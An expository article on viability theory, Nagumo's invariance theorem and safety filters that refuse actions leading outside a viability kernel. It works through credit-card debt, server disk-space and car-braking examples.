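# Viability theory and set invariance as a basis for refusing unsafe actions

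## Staying inside a set of constraints: the basic ideas

Viability theory is a branch of mathematics about systems that must stay within limits as they change. Its central problem is to find the states from which a controller can keep a system within its limits forever. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began developing it in the 1970s, mainly for use in economics and biology. Control engineers use the same ideas under other names to decide when a robot or vehicle should override an instruction.

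The hard cases are actions that break no rule when taken but make a later breach unavoidable. A check that compares only the present state with the rules allows them. Viability theory gives a stricter test, under which an action is refused if nothing done afterwards could keep the system within its limits.

### A credit card with a limit

Suppose a credit card has a limit of $10,000 and charges 2% interest a month, and its holder can afford to repay at most $150 a month. At a debt of $7,500, the monthly interest is $150, so repaying $150 keeps the debt constant. At $8,000, the interest is $160. Even if the holder stops buying anything and repays $150 every month, the debt grows, slowly at first, and passes $10,000 in the 82nd month. Exceeding the limit was therefore unavoidable from the start, although the holder stays within it for almost seven years.

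The *state* of a system is the list of quantities that, together with future actions and disturbances, determines what the system does next. For the card it is a single number, the debt $x$. The *action* $u$ is the month's purchases minus the month's repayment, and it ranges from −150 to, say, 1,000. The available actions can depend on the state (nobody repays more than they owe), so $U(x)$ stands for the set of actions available in state $x$. The *dynamics* are the law by which the state changes. In steps, they take the form

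$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k), \qquad u_k \in U(x_k),$$

and for the card $f(x,u) = 1.02x + u$. In continuous time, $f$ gives the velocity of the state instead of the next state:

$$x'(t) = f(x(t), u(t)), \qquad u(t) \in U(x(t)).$$

If interest accrues continuously, the card's debt $x$ follows $x' = 0.02x + u$. The *constraint set* $K$ contains the states that break no rule now, which here are the debts from 0 to 10,000.

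The card has the same critical debt, $7,500, in both versions, but a system that moves in steps can behave very differently from its continuous counterpart. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, give the example of the logistic equation $x' = rx(1-x)$, a standard model of population growth. Every trajectory that starts between 0 and 1 stays there, for any $r \geq 0$. In the step-by-step version, $x_{n+1} = rx_n(1-x_n)$ with $r$ above 4, almost every starting point in the interval eventually leads out of it. The points that stay form a Cantor set, an infinite set of points that contains no interval.

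Choosing the state also requires care when a rule concerns the past. For example, a rule may allow someone to delete a file only if they have already backed it up, and a list of the files now on the disk does not show whether they have. One remedy is to add a record of backups to the state. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) instead classifies whole histories, counting a history as a failure if no future actions could still satisfy the rule.

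### Invariance, viability and the kernel

A set $A$ is *invariant* if no trajectory that starts in it ever leaves. Nobody is steering in this definition. The dynamics are fixed, and if several trajectories start from one state, all of them must stay:

$$\forall x_0 \in A,\ \ \forall \text{ trajectories from } x_0,\ \ \forall k \geq 0:\quad x_k \in A.$$

A set is *viable*, or *controlled invariant*, if from every state in it some choice of actions keeps the system inside forever:

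$$\forall x_0 \in A,\ \ \exists \text{ a trajectory from } x_0 \text{ such that } \forall k \geq 0:\quad x_k \in A.$$

The debts from $0 to $7,500 form a viable set, since full repayment always keeps the debt from rising. If the holder sets up a standing order for $150 a month (or the whole debt, if that is less) and cuts up the card, the dynamics are fixed, so the same set is invariant. The full range up to $10,000 is not even viable, because of what happens at $8,000. Viability and invariance coincide for a closed set when each starting state has only one trajectory, as Aubin (1999) notes in *The Method of Characteristics Revisited*.

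For systems that move in discrete steps, let $\Phi(x)$ be the set of all states that can follow $x$. Then $A$ is viable exactly when, for every $x$ in $A$, $\Phi(x)$ contains at least one state in $A$. It is invariant exactly when, for every $x$ in $A$, all of $\Phi(x)$ lies in $A$. Aubin and colleagues call this a tautology, but add that proving the continuous-time version takes almost all the fundamental theorems of functional analysis. In continuous time there is no next state to check, so the test examines the directions of motion at the edge of the set. Nagumo's theorem addresses this case.

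Most constraint sets are not viable as they stand. The *viability kernel* of $K$ is the part of it from which safety remains possible:

$$\mathrm{Viab}(K) = \{x_0 \in K \mid \exists \text{ a trajectory from } x_0 \text{ such that } \forall k \geq 0,\ x_k \in K\}.$$

The viability kernel is itself viable. If a trajectory from $x_0$ stays in $K$ forever, so does the part from $x_1$ onward, so $x_1$ and every later state also belong to the kernel. The kernel contains every other viable subset of $K$, because each state in such a subset has a trajectory that never leaves $K$. It is therefore the largest viable subset. From any state of $K$ outside the kernel, every trajectory leaves $K$ in finite time, though the time can be long.

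For the card, the kernel is the range of balances from $0 to $7,500. Raising the limit to $20,000 would not enlarge it. A holder who owes $8,000 would still exceed the limit, but after about thirteen and a half years instead of seven.

Names for these sets vary. *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems* (Turriff and Broucke, 2009) calls the constraint set the "safe set", which can mislead because the set includes states from which failure is certain.

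Simulation cannot establish that a state belongs to the kernel, because a computer can run only a finite number of steps and the definition requires staying within the constraints forever. Patrick Saint-Pierre devised an algorithm that works on whole sets of states instead. In the card example, it first discards every debt from which the holder must break the limit within a month, which leaves debts up to about $9,951. It then discards every debt from which the holder cannot stay in that smaller range, which leaves debts up to about $9,903. As the step is repeated, the upper bound approaches $7,500. Aubin and colleagues warn that the algorithm's tables of points become very large once the state has more than four or five dimensions.

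Knowing the kernel, one can read off which actions are safe in each state. The *regulation map* lists them:

$$R_K(x) = \{u \in U(x) \mid f(x,u) \in \mathrm{Viab}(K)\}.$$

A cardholder who owes $5,000 may take any of the available actions. One who owes $7,000 may add up to $360 in net purchases, because interest brings the debt to $7,140 before the month's spending. One who owes $7,500 has only one action left, which is to repay the full $150.

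### Adding a disturbance

A *disturbance* $w$ is an influence on the system that the controller does not choose. Suppose unexpected bills can add up to $50 a month to the card debt. The dynamics become $x_{k+1} = 1.02x_k + u_k + w_k$, with $w_k$ anywhere from 0 to 50. In the worst month, a repayment of $150 now reduces the debt by only $100, which is enough to cover the interest on $5,000. The set of debts from which the holder can guarantee to stay within the limit therefore shrinks by a third.

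The definition has to change to match. Let $W(x)$ be the set of disturbances possible in state $x$. A set $V$ is viable despite them if

$$\forall x \in V,\ \ \exists u \in U(x),\ \ \forall w \in W(x):\quad f(x,u,w) \in V.$$

The order of the two middle phrases matters. "There exists an action such that for all disturbances" means that the controller chooses first, and its action must work for every disturbance. The reverse order, "for all disturbances there exists an action", lets the controller see the disturbance before choosing. A goalkeeper facing a penalty may have a dive that saves each possible shot, but no single dive that saves them all. In the card example, the order makes no difference because full repayment is the best response to any bill.

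At each step, the controller picks an action, a disturbance follows, and the controller sees the new state before picking again. Aubin and colleagues use the term *guaranteed viability kernel* for the set of starting states from which the controller can keep the system within its constraints forever, whichever allowed disturbances occur.

| What influences the system | What must hold | Largest set of such states in $K$ |
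|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Some choice of actions keeps it in $K$ | Viability kernel |
| Disturbances only | It stays in $K$ under every disturbance | Invariance kernel |
| Both | Some way of acting keeps it in $K$ under every disturbance | Guaranteed viability kernel |

The calculation ignores how likely each disturbance is, so a $50 bill counts in full even if it comes only once in ten years. It leaves out a $60 bill because that lies outside $W$. A holder who owes $5,000, repays $150 and receives that $60 bill ends the month at $5,010, outside the guaranteed kernel. The usefulness of the guarantee therefore depends on which disturbances the modeller includes in $W$.

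### The refusal rule

Let $V$ be the viability kernel, or the guaranteed kernel if there are disturbances. The rule is then:

$$\text{in a state } x \in V,\ \text{refuse } u \text{ exactly when } \exists w \in W(x) \text{ such that } f(x,u,w) \notin V.$$

The rule is to refuse an action if some possible next state lies outside the kernel. Suppose again that there are no surprise bills, and that a holder who owes $7,000 wants to spend $600. A bank that followed the rule would decline the purchase because the debt would rise to $7,740, which is outside the kernel even though it is more than $2,000 below the limit. The bank would approve a purchase of $300, because the resulting debt of $7,440 is inside the kernel.

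The rule never runs out of permitted actions, because each one leads to another state in the kernel, and every state in the kernel has at least one action that keeps the system there. It is also the least restrictive rule with a guarantee. Allowing even one more action in some state would let the system leave the kernel, and from there nobody can guarantee that a breach will be prevented. Aubin and colleagues prove this for systems that move in steps, showing that the regulation map is the largest map under which the whole kernel stays invariant. Stricter rules are also safe if they leave at least one permitted action in every state.

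With disturbances, "unavoidable" is slightly too strong a word for what the rule prevents. Outside the guaranteed kernel, the holder can no longer be sure of staying within the limit whatever happens, but may still do so if there is a run of small bills.

The rule doesn't help a system that is already outside the kernel. At a debt of $8,000, every action leads to another state outside the kernel, so the test rejects full repayment as well as a shopping trip, even though repayment gives the cardholder more time. Aubin and colleagues list other ways to restore viability: changing the dynamics, resetting the state, or letting the constraints change over time. For the cardholder, these would be a lower interest rate, a gift from a relative, and a limit that keeps rising as fast as the debt.

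The rule also doesn't rank the permitted actions. At $7,000, it permits either a repayment of $150 or a purchase of $360. The purchase is safe in the theory's sense, but it takes the debt to exactly $7,500, where repaying $150 is the only permitted action every month from then on. Choosing among permitted actions requires a further aim, such as comfort, profit or speed. Aubin and colleagues describe two simple ways of choosing that need no forecast of the future. "Slow" evolutions use the permitted action closest to a fixed reference, often the smallest action. "Heavy" evolutions keep the previous action until viability is at stake.

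### The parts of a safety filter

Engineers implement the refusal rule with a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and passes, changes or replaces it. The proposed actions may come from a learning program or a person. *Safety with Agency* (2025), for example, presents a filter for human drivers in motor racing. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) brought many existing designs into one framework that later papers draw on.

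A safety filter has three parts. The *monitor* $\Delta$ takes a state and a proposed action and returns a number, the safety margin. The *fallback policy* $\pi_0$ supplies the actions to take when the filter rejects the proposed one. The *intervention rule* settles when and how the fallback takes over, and the simplest kind is a switch:

$$\text{action taken} = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } \Delta(x,u) \geq 0,\\ \pi_0(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

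For the card without surprise bills, the margin could be $7,500 minus next month's debt, and the fallback could be for the bank to freeze the card and collect $150 a month.

The fallback matters because refusing an action can itself be unsafe. At a debt of $7,500, a bank that declines every purchase and collects nothing lets the debt rise to $7,650, which is outside the kernel. Doing nothing is one of the actions in $U(x)$, so it has to pass the same test as the others.

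The fallback need not be the best one possible. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) contains a theorem that holds for any fallback policy, as long as the monitor accurately predicts whether that policy will keep the system safe. But a poor fallback makes the filter refuse more actions. If the bank can collect only $100 a month, it can't keep a debt above $5,000 from growing, so it must start declining purchases at $5,000 even though the holder could have managed $7,500. The filter is least restrictive only relative to its own fallback. To refuse no more than the kernel requires, it needs a fallback that keeps the system safe from every state in the kernel.

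Some filters adjust an action instead of replacing it as a switch does. For the $600 purchase at a debt of $7,000, such a filter would reduce the purchase to $360, the nearest permitted amount. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes both methods as binary because each acts only when the margin falls below a threshold. The racing filter in *Safety with Agency* adjusts the driver's actions and aims to change them as little as possible.

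### History

Mitio Nagumo presented the founding result in a 1942 paper written in German. *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (Menner and Lavretsky, 2024) made it available in English. Nagumo distinguished the two main ideas. He called a set "admissible" if, starting from each of its points, at least one solution of a differential equation stays in the set for some time, and a "majorant" if every solution stays.

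Nagumo's paper has no controller, but the distinction between viable and invariant sets is still needed because a differential equation can have several solutions from one starting point. For example, under $x' = 2\sqrt{|x|}$, a state starting at 0 can remain there forever or follow $x = t^2$. The set containing only 0 is therefore viable but not invariant.

*Control Barrier Functions* (2019) mentions several independent rediscoveries of Nagumo's conditions, including those by Jean-Michel Bony and Haïm Brezis around the 1970s. Control theorists also arrived at the viability kernel separately. In *Invariance Kernels of Single-Input Planar Nonlinear Systems* (2012), Maggiore, Rawn and Lehn identify it with the "maximal controlled invariant set" and trace the study of such sets to work on linear systems by Wonham and Morse and by Basile and Marro.

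According to Aubin and colleagues, Aubin's programme began in 1976 as an attempt to express mathematically the title of *Chance and Necessity*, by the French biologist Jacques Monod. Chance became the differential inclusion $x'(t) \in F(x(t))$, which gives each state a set of possible velocities, whereas an ordinary differential equation gives only one. Necessity became the constraint $x(t) \in K$. Aubin wanted a mathematics of adaptation for economies and organisms that must stay within their constraints even though nobody steers them toward an optimum.

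In *Viability Theory* (1991), Aubin credited Nagumo with the first viability theorem and extended the theory from differential equations to differential inclusions and control systems. The 2011 book, which he wrote with Alexandre Bayen and Saint-Pierre, serves as a second edition and includes many examples computed with kernel algorithms. It omits several subjects of the first book for lack of room, above all differential games, in which two or more players act on the same system.

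## Nagumo's theorem: checking safety at the boundary

For a system that moves continuously, checking invariance from the definition requires knowing whole trajectories, and most differential equations have no formula for their trajectories. Nagumo's theorem lets us check velocities instead. If the velocity at every point on the boundary of a set points inward or along the boundary, no trajectory leaves the set.

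"Inward or along the edge" has an obvious meaning when the edge is a smooth curve. Many constraint sets have corners or spikes, and the theorem covers those too, so it needs a definition of these directions that works for any closed set.

### The tangent cone

The *tangent cone* to a set $K$ at a point $x$ contains the directions in which one can start to move from $x$ without leaving $K$ to first order. Let $d(y, K)$ be the distance from a point $y$ to the nearest point of $K$. The tangent cone is

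$$T_K(x) = \left\{ v \;\middle|\; \liminf_{s \to 0^+} \frac{d(x + sv,\, K)}{s} = 0 \right\}.$$

A short straight step in the direction $v$ goes from $x$ to $x + sv$. The direction belongs to the cone if arbitrarily short steps can make the distance from $x + sv$ to $K$, divided by $s$, as small as one likes.

At the point $(1, 0)$ on the edge of the disc of radius 1 around the origin, the direction $(0, 1)$ is tangent to the disc. A step of size $s$ in this direction ends at $(1, s)$, which is outside the disc by $\sqrt{1 + s^2} - 1$, or about $s^2/2$ for small $s$. Dividing by $s$ leaves about $s/2$, which shrinks to zero as $s$ does, so the direction is in the cone even though every step along it ends outside the disc. The direction $(1, 0)$ points straight out, so a step of size $s$ ends a distance $s$ outside the disc. The ratio is always 1, so this direction is not in the cone.

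At an interior point of $K$, short steps in every direction stay inside, so the cone is the whole space. At a smooth edge, it is a half-space bounded by the tangent line or plane. At the bottom left corner of a square, it is the quarter-plane of directions that go neither down nor left. At the inward corner of an L-shaped room, it is three quarters of the plane. If $K$ is a single point, the cone contains only the zero velocity, because any movement leaves the set.

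Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi introduced the idea independently around 1930. Bouligand called it the "contingent", which is why it is also known as the *contingent cone*. According to Aubin, Severi noted in print that his own work came first but did not reproach Bouligand, since he too preferred to think about a subject before reading what others had written.

### The theorem

Let the state follow $x' = f(x)$, and let $K$ be closed, meaning that it includes its edge. Suppose also that $f$ is *locally Lipschitz*: near every point there is a constant $\lambda$ such that the velocities at two states differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the states. This guarantees that only one trajectory starts from each state. Then

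$$K \text{ is invariant} \iff f(x) \in T_K(x) \ \text{ for every } x \in K.$$

Interior points always satisfy the condition because their tangent cone is the whole space. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) notes that the condition therefore needs checking only at the boundary.

In the earlier credit card example, the limit is $10,000, interest is 2% a month and the standing order pays $150 a month. At the upper edge of the constraint set, the debt changes at $0.02 \times 10{,}000 - 150 = 50$ dollars a month. The tangent cone there contains only velocities of zero or less, so the full range of debts up to $10,000 fails Nagumo's condition. At $7,500 the velocity is zero, so the range of debts up to $7,500 passes at its upper edge. The theorem can confirm or reject a proposed set, but it doesn't give a method for finding one, which requires computation.

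The velocity must depend on the state alone. Livesay (2025), in *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones*, gives the example $x' = 1 - t$ with $K$ the nonnegative numbers. A trajectory that starts at $x = 0$ when $t = 0$ moves inward until $t = 1$, then turns around, returns to 0 at $t = 2$ and leaves $K$. Checking the boundary only at the starting time would miss this. Making time part of the state fixes the problem, because the condition then fails at every boundary point with $t > 1$.

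### Why the condition works

To prove necessity, suppose that the trajectory from $x$ stays in $K$. After a short time $s$, the trajectory is at $x + s f(x)$ plus an error that shrinks faster than $s$. Since this position is in $K$, the distance from $x + s f(x)$ to $K$ is at most the size of the error. That distance divided by $s$ therefore goes to zero as $s$ does, so $f(x)$ is in the tangent cone.

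Sufficiency is harder to prove. The condition concerns only the first instant of movement from each point, and departures from $K$ too small to matter at first order might add up over time. Aubin's proof rules this out by modifying Euler's method, which approximates a trajectory by short straight steps. After each step, the proof moves the endpoint to the nearest point of $K$.

These corrections become negligible as the steps get shorter. Suppose a point circles the edge of the unit disc at speed 1. With time steps of 0.1, each correction is about 0.005, and the corrections in one full turn add up to about 0.31. With steps of 0.01, the total is about 0.03. In the limit, the corrections disappear and the path becomes a true solution of the equation that never leaves $K$.

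This argument requires only that $f$ be continuous, but it guarantees only that at least one trajectory from each point of $K$ stays in $K$, at least for a short time. This means that $K$ is viable over that time. If there are no other trajectories, $K$ is also invariant.

*Invariance Theorems for Differential Inclusions*, a chapter of Aubin's 1991 book, contains a different proof that makes the role of the Lipschitz condition visible. Suppose the state has strayed to a distance $g$ from $K$. At the nearest point of $K$, the velocity does not lead away from the set. The velocity at the actual state differs from that one by at most $\lambda g$, so the distance can grow no faster than

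$$g' \leq \lambda g, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad g(t) \leq g(0)\, e^{\lambda t}.$$

A state that starts in $K$ has $g(0) = 0$, and the distance stays zero because it can grow only if it is already positive.

### The condition as an inequality

Engineers usually describe a set $K$ by a function $h$, where $K = \{x \mid h(x) \geq 0\}$ and $h$ is zero on the boundary. For example, the unit disc can be described by $h(x) = 1 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$. The gradient $\nabla h$ points in the direction in which $h$ increases fastest, so at the boundary it points straight into the set.

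A short step from an edge point changes $h$ from zero to approximately $s\, \nabla h(x) \cdot v$. If the gradient is not zero, the tangent cone therefore consists of the directions with $\nabla h(x) \cdot v \geq 0$, and Nagumo's condition becomes

$$\nabla h(x) \cdot f(x) \geq 0 \quad \text{whenever } h(x) = 0.$$

By the chain rule, the left side is the rate at which $h$ changes along the trajectory, so the inequality requires that $h$ not be falling when it is zero. This condition is much easier to check than the distance limit because it needs only one derivative and one multiplication at each boundary point.

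Konda, Ames and Coogan (2019), in *Characterizing Safety*, state this version under the conditions that trajectories are unique and the gradient does not vanish anywhere on the boundary. Papers often quote the inequality without these conditions, but if either one fails, a system can satisfy the inequality and still leave the set.

### A rotation and two failures

The rotation $x_1' = x_2$, $x_2' = -x_1$ satisfies both provisos. On the unit disc,

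$$\nabla h \cdot f = -2x_1 x_2 + 2 x_2 x_1 = 0.$$

The velocity is tangent to the edge everywhere, and the disc is invariant, with every trajectory moving in a circle around the origin.

An arbitrarily small disturbance can break this invariance. Livesay adds a small constant push $\varepsilon$ to the right, which makes the velocity at $(1, 0)$ point out of the disc. The trajectories are still circles, but they are centred at $(0, -\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a state that starts at the top of the disc, one unit from the origin, is 1.02 units from the origin at the bottom of its circle.

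Livesay also proves a stricter theorem for sets that stay invariant under small pushes. The theorem replaces the tangent cone with a smaller one, which contains a direction only if short steps in all nearby directions stay in the set. At a smooth edge, the smaller cone contains only directions that point strictly inward. The system $x' = -x$ passes this test on the disc because its velocity at the edge points to the centre. The disc stays invariant under any constant push up to half as strong as that velocity.

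Passing the stricter test everywhere does not guarantee that the system can withstand the same size of push everywhere. In Livesay's example, a state moves straight up at speed 1 inside the parabola $x_2 \geq x_1^2$. From each starting point it can withstand some push for some time. But any constant sideways push, however weak, eventually carries it out of the parabola, because the walls get steeper as they rise. Starting from the lowest point with a push of 0.01, it leaves after 10,000 units of time.

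The second example breaks the requirement of unique trajectories. Let $K$ be the numbers up to 0 and let

$$x' = 3x^{2/3}.$$

At the edge the velocity is zero, which is in the tangent cone, so the condition holds. One solution that starts at 0 stays there forever. Another is $x = t^3$, whose derivative $3t^2$ equals $3(t^3)^{2/3}$ as the equation requires, and it leaves $K$ immediately. Infinitely many others stay at 0 for some length of time and then leave, so $K$ is viable but not invariant.

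The Lipschitz condition fails at 0, on the boundary of $K$. When the state is a millionth of a unit outside $K$, the distance grows at 300 times its own size per unit of time, and this factor grows without bound as the state approaches 0, so no $\lambda$ satisfies $g' \leq \lambda g$. Aubin observes that invariance depends on how the system behaves outside $K$, whereas viability depends only on the velocities inside. If the velocity were zero for all positive $x$, the set would be invariant, even with the same velocities inside it. A Lipschitz condition limits how abruptly the velocity can change just outside $K$, which makes it safe to check only $K$.

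Real controllers can run into this problem. Many safety filters compute each action by solving a small optimisation problem, and Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* that the resulting controller is often continuous, but that requiring it to be locally Lipschitz is usually too strict. They prove that continuity is enough to keep the state in the set if, in a thin band outside the set, the most violated constraint does not get worse. The equation $x' = 3x^{2/3}$ fails this extra condition because every positive $x$ keeps growing.

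In the third example the gradient vanishes. Let $K$ again be the numbers up to 0, but describe it by $h(x) = -x^3$, and let the state move right at constant speed, $x' = 1$. The gradient is $-3x^2$, which is zero at the edge, so $\nabla h \cdot f = 0$ and the inequality holds, yet the state leaves $K$. Nagumo's theorem still gives the right answer, since the tangent cone at 0 contains only velocities of zero or less and the actual velocity is 1. The error came from replacing the tangent cone condition with the gradient inequality. Describing the same set by $h(x) = -x$ gives $\nabla h \cdot f = -1$, which violates the inequality.

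The two failures are closely related, as Konda and colleagues show with a mirror image of this example. If $x' = 1$ and $y = x^3$, then $y' = 3x^2 = 3y^{2/3}$. The steady motion of the third example becomes the ambiguous motion of the second when we measure it by $x^3$, which has zero slope at $x = 0$.

A designer can accidentally create a vanishing gradient by combining two constraints that must both hold, $h_1 \geq 0$ and $h_2 \geq 0$, into the product $h_1 h_2$. The product's gradient is $h_1 \nabla h_2 + h_2 \nabla h_1$, which is zero at any corner where both functions are zero. The product is also positive when both constraints fail. For example, the set $x_1 x_2 \geq 0$ contains the quadrant where both coordinates are negative as well as the one where both are positive.

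### Corners and infinitely many constraints

Keeping the constraints separate is safer. At a corner, two or more of them are *active*, meaning that their functions are zero there. The natural test requires $\nabla h_i(x) \cdot f(x) \geq 0$ for each active constraint. According to *Invariance Theorems for Differential Inclusions*, these inequalities describe the tangent cone correctly if there is a direction in which all the active functions increase at a positive rate.

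Without the proviso, a state can satisfy the inequalities and still leave the region. An example is the region between the curves $x_2 = x_1^3$ and $x_2 = -x_1^3$ to the right of the origin, which narrows to a spike at the origin. Its constraint functions are $x_1^3 - x_2$ and $x_1^3 + x_2$. Their gradients at the origin, $(0, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, point in opposite directions, so no direction increases both functions at a positive rate. Moving right by $s$ increases both, but only by $s^3$, so the rate at the origin is zero. A state at the origin with velocity $(-1, 0)$ satisfies both inequalities, because both rates are zero, but it leaves the region immediately.

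Cohen and colleagues extended the test to sets with infinitely many constraints. Such sets arise when a filter relies on a fallback policy. Suppose that an engineer knows a small set in which the fallback can keep the system forever. A larger safe set then contains every state from which the fallback would bring the system into the small set within, say, two seconds, without breaking a rule on the way. The rule has to hold at every moment $\tau$ of those two seconds, so there is one constraint for each $\tau$:

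$$K = \{x \mid h(\tau, x) \geq 0 \ \text{ for all } \tau \in \mathcal{T}\}.$$

Their theorem has the same form as the one for finitely many constraints. If the dynamics are locally Lipschitz and, at each edge point, a single direction increases all the active functions at a positive rate, then $K$ is invariant exactly when $\nabla h(\tau, x) \cdot f(x) \geq 0$ for every active $\tau$, where the gradient is taken with respect to the state $x$. To prove sufficiency, they combine the inward directions into a smooth inward push and add a small amount of it to the dynamics. Every active function then strictly increases at the edge, so the modified system cannot leave $K$. As the push shrinks to zero, the modified trajectories converge to the original ones, which must therefore also stay in it.

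The index set $\mathcal{T}$ must be compact, which here means bounded and closed. Otherwise the test can miss the boundary. For example, the constraints $1/n - x \geq 0$ for $n = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ together describe the numbers up to 0. At $x = 0$, none of these constraints is active, so a state moving right would pass the test. Adding the limiting constraint $-x \geq 0$ makes the index set compact, and the test then detects the violation.

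A computer can check only finitely many constraints. Cohen and colleagues show that a finite sample is enough if the controller meets each sampled constraint with a margin and the samples are close enough together for that margin. They tested this on a simulated object that had to stay within one unit of the origin with limited acceleration, using 42 constraints to represent a two-second fallback. A standard filter, which also restricts actions before the state reaches the edge, found no permissible action at some states in the safe set because its limit on how fast each constraint function could fall was too rigid. When the filter could adjust that limit from state to state, it found an action everywhere in the set.

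### When a controller chooses the velocity

So far each state has had one velocity. A controller makes several available, and they form the set

$$F(x) = \{f(x,u) \mid u \in U(x)\}.$$

For a set to be viable, the controller needs only one good choice at each state. Aubin (1991), in *Viability Theorems for Differential Inclusions*, proves that, under conditions explained below, a closed set $K$ is viable exactly when

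$$F(x) \cap T_K(x) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } x \in K.$$

At every point of $K$, at least one available velocity must lie in the tangent cone. If the velocities come from disturbances instead of choices, all of them must lie in the cone for $K$ to be invariant.

For the credit card with continuous interest, the available velocities at a debt of $10,000 run from 50 to 1,200 dollars a month. All are positive, so the full range of debts is not viable. At $7,500, the velocities run from 0 to 1,150. Only 0 is in the tangent cone, and it requires repaying at the maximum rate.

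The theorem requires $F$ to have a closed graph, convex and compact values, and linear growth. An example from Aubin shows why convexity matters. An object on the interval $[-1, 1]$ has velocity −1 to the right of 0 and +1 to the left, and at 0 it can take either velocity. Every point has an available velocity in its tangent cone, but no trajectory can start at 0. The object cannot move right, because everywhere to the right of 0 it can only move left, and it cannot move left for the corresponding reason. It also cannot stay at 0, because the set of available velocities there, $\{-1, +1\}$, does not contain zero.

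A *convex* set contains every average of its members. Making the set of velocities at 0 convex adds every velocity between −1 and +1, including zero, so the object can rest at the midpoint. The proof builds approximate trajectories, which in this case may switch faster and faster between left and right. Their limit moves at the average velocity, and convexity ensures that this velocity is available.

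A *closed graph* means that if a sequence of states converges, and an available velocity at each of them converges too, then the limiting velocity is available at the limiting state. Suppose that the object at 0 could only move left. The set of velocities there would be convex, but the graph would not be closed, because the velocity +1 would be available at every point just to the left of 0 but not at 0 itself. Again, no trajectory could start at 0.

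*Compact* values are bounded and include their own limits, so the speeds available at any one state are bounded. *Linear growth* also limits how speeds increase across states, requiring them to be at most $c(|x| + 1)$ for some constant $c$. This keeps the approximate trajectories from becoming arbitrarily steep, so that a limit exists, and it prevents the state from reaching infinity in finite time. Without this condition, a solution can stay in the set for as long as it exists and still not last forever. Under $x' = x^2$, for example, a state that starts at 1 follows $x = 1/(1-t)$, which stays non-negative but grows to infinity as $t$ approaches 1. If $K$ is bounded, a trajectory that stays in $K$ cannot grow to infinity.

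Aubin calls convexity the only truly restrictive condition. A device with only a few fixed settings, such as a heater that is either on or off, violates it. Rapid switching partly gets around this. Aubin and Cellina (1982) present the relevant theorem in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*. If the sets of available velocities are compact and vary with the state in a Lipschitz way, trajectories that use only those velocities can come arbitrarily close to any trajectory that also uses their averages. But a trajectory close to one inside $K$ may itself go slightly outside, so a device that switches needs a margin at the boundary.

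The theorem places no restriction on the controller in the interior of $K$, where every velocity is in the tangent cone. A filter built directly on it would do nothing until the state reached the boundary and then intervene suddenly. Konda and colleagues warn that such a controller may be discontinuous and sensitive to noise and modelling errors. Practical filters therefore impose a related inequality throughout $K$, as in the example of a braking car.

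### Systems that move in steps

As stated earlier, when the state moves in steps, the set $V$ is viable exactly when every state in it has an action that keeps the next state in $V$.

$$\forall x \in V,\ \ \exists u \in U(x): \quad f(x,u) \in V.$$

The proof repeats the same step. The successor is in $V$, so it also has such an action, and so on forever. The argument doesn't use distances or derivatives, or require anything to be convex or continuous, so it applies to states such as the contents of a folder or the permissions of a user account, for which "velocity" and "tangent" have no meaning.

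Suppose a server fills 5 GB of its disk with logs every hour. A clean-up job restores the free space to 60 GB by the end of the hour, but it can start only if at least 10 GB are free for temporary files. Once an hour, a program chooses between cleaning up, waiting and downloading data. Free space must never fall below zero. With 7 GB free, the server still meets this constraint, but the clean-up can no longer start and the disk will be full within two hours. The states with at least 10 GB free form a viable set, because cleaning up leads from each of them to 60 GB.

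With 12 GB free, waiting has to be refused because it leaves 7 GB. With 40 GB free, waiting is safe, but a 30 GB download is not, since it leaves 5 GB after the hour's logs. The download takes the server from well inside the viable set to outside it without passing through the edge at exactly 10 GB. Nagumo's theorem only needs a condition at the edge because a continuous trajectory has to cross the edge of a set to leave it. A program's action can jump over the edge, so a check only near the edge doesn't stop unsafe actions that start further inside. Software agents delete directories, send messages and transfer money in single operations, and each of these can be such a jump.

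Converting a continuous system into discrete steps can also break invariance. The rotation keeps the unit disc invariant, but an ordinary Euler step of 0.1 from the edge ends 1.005 units from the origin. Without correction, the simulated state spirals outward and is about 37% farther from the origin after one turn. Aubin and Cellina avoid this by using the velocity at the end of each step instead of the beginning. If $K$ is convex and compact, and the conditions of their viability theorem hold, then for every step size there is a sequence of such steps that stays in $K$. For the rotation, a step of 0.1 from the edge then ends 0.995 units from the origin, inside the disc.

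If the controlled system moves continuously, as a robot does, checking the state at the end of each step is not enough. The robot could collide with an obstacle between two checks and be clear of it at both. A program whose operations each complete as a unit may have no intermediate states to check.

The step-by-step condition requires more checking than Nagumo's because someone must find an action that keeps the system in the set for every state in it, not only for those on the edge. It also requires predicting the successor $f(x,u)$. This is simple arithmetic for the server, but when an agent runs an unfamiliar script, the successor may depend on what the script does and on files the agent has not read. If the prediction is wrong, the filter can approve an action that takes the system out of the viable set, even if the set itself is correct.

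## A car braking before a wall

For a car driving straight at a wall, school mechanics supplies both things that the refusal rule needs: a viable set and a prediction of the next state. The state consists of the distance $d$ to the wall, in metres, and the speed $v$ towards it, in metres per second. The action $u$ is the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes. The dynamics are

$$d' = -v, \qquad v' = u, \qquad u \geq -a,$$

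where $a$ is the strongest braking the car can manage. The car cannot reverse, so braking ends when it stands still. The constraint set $K$ contains every state with $d \geq 0$, and touching the wall at zero speed counts as safe.

### The distance needed to stop

This constraint set is not controlled invariant. If the car reaches the wall at 20 m/s, the distance is shrinking by 20 metres a second whatever the driver does, because the pedals affect the distance only by changing the speed. No available velocity points back into $K$, so the boundary condition of Nagumo's theorem fails.

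Under full braking, the car stops after $v/a$ seconds. Its average speed until then is $v/2$, so it covers $v^2/(2a)$ metres. The viability kernel is therefore

$$\mathrm{Viab}(K) = \left\{ (d, v) \;\middle|\; d \geq \frac{v^2}{2a} \right\}.$$

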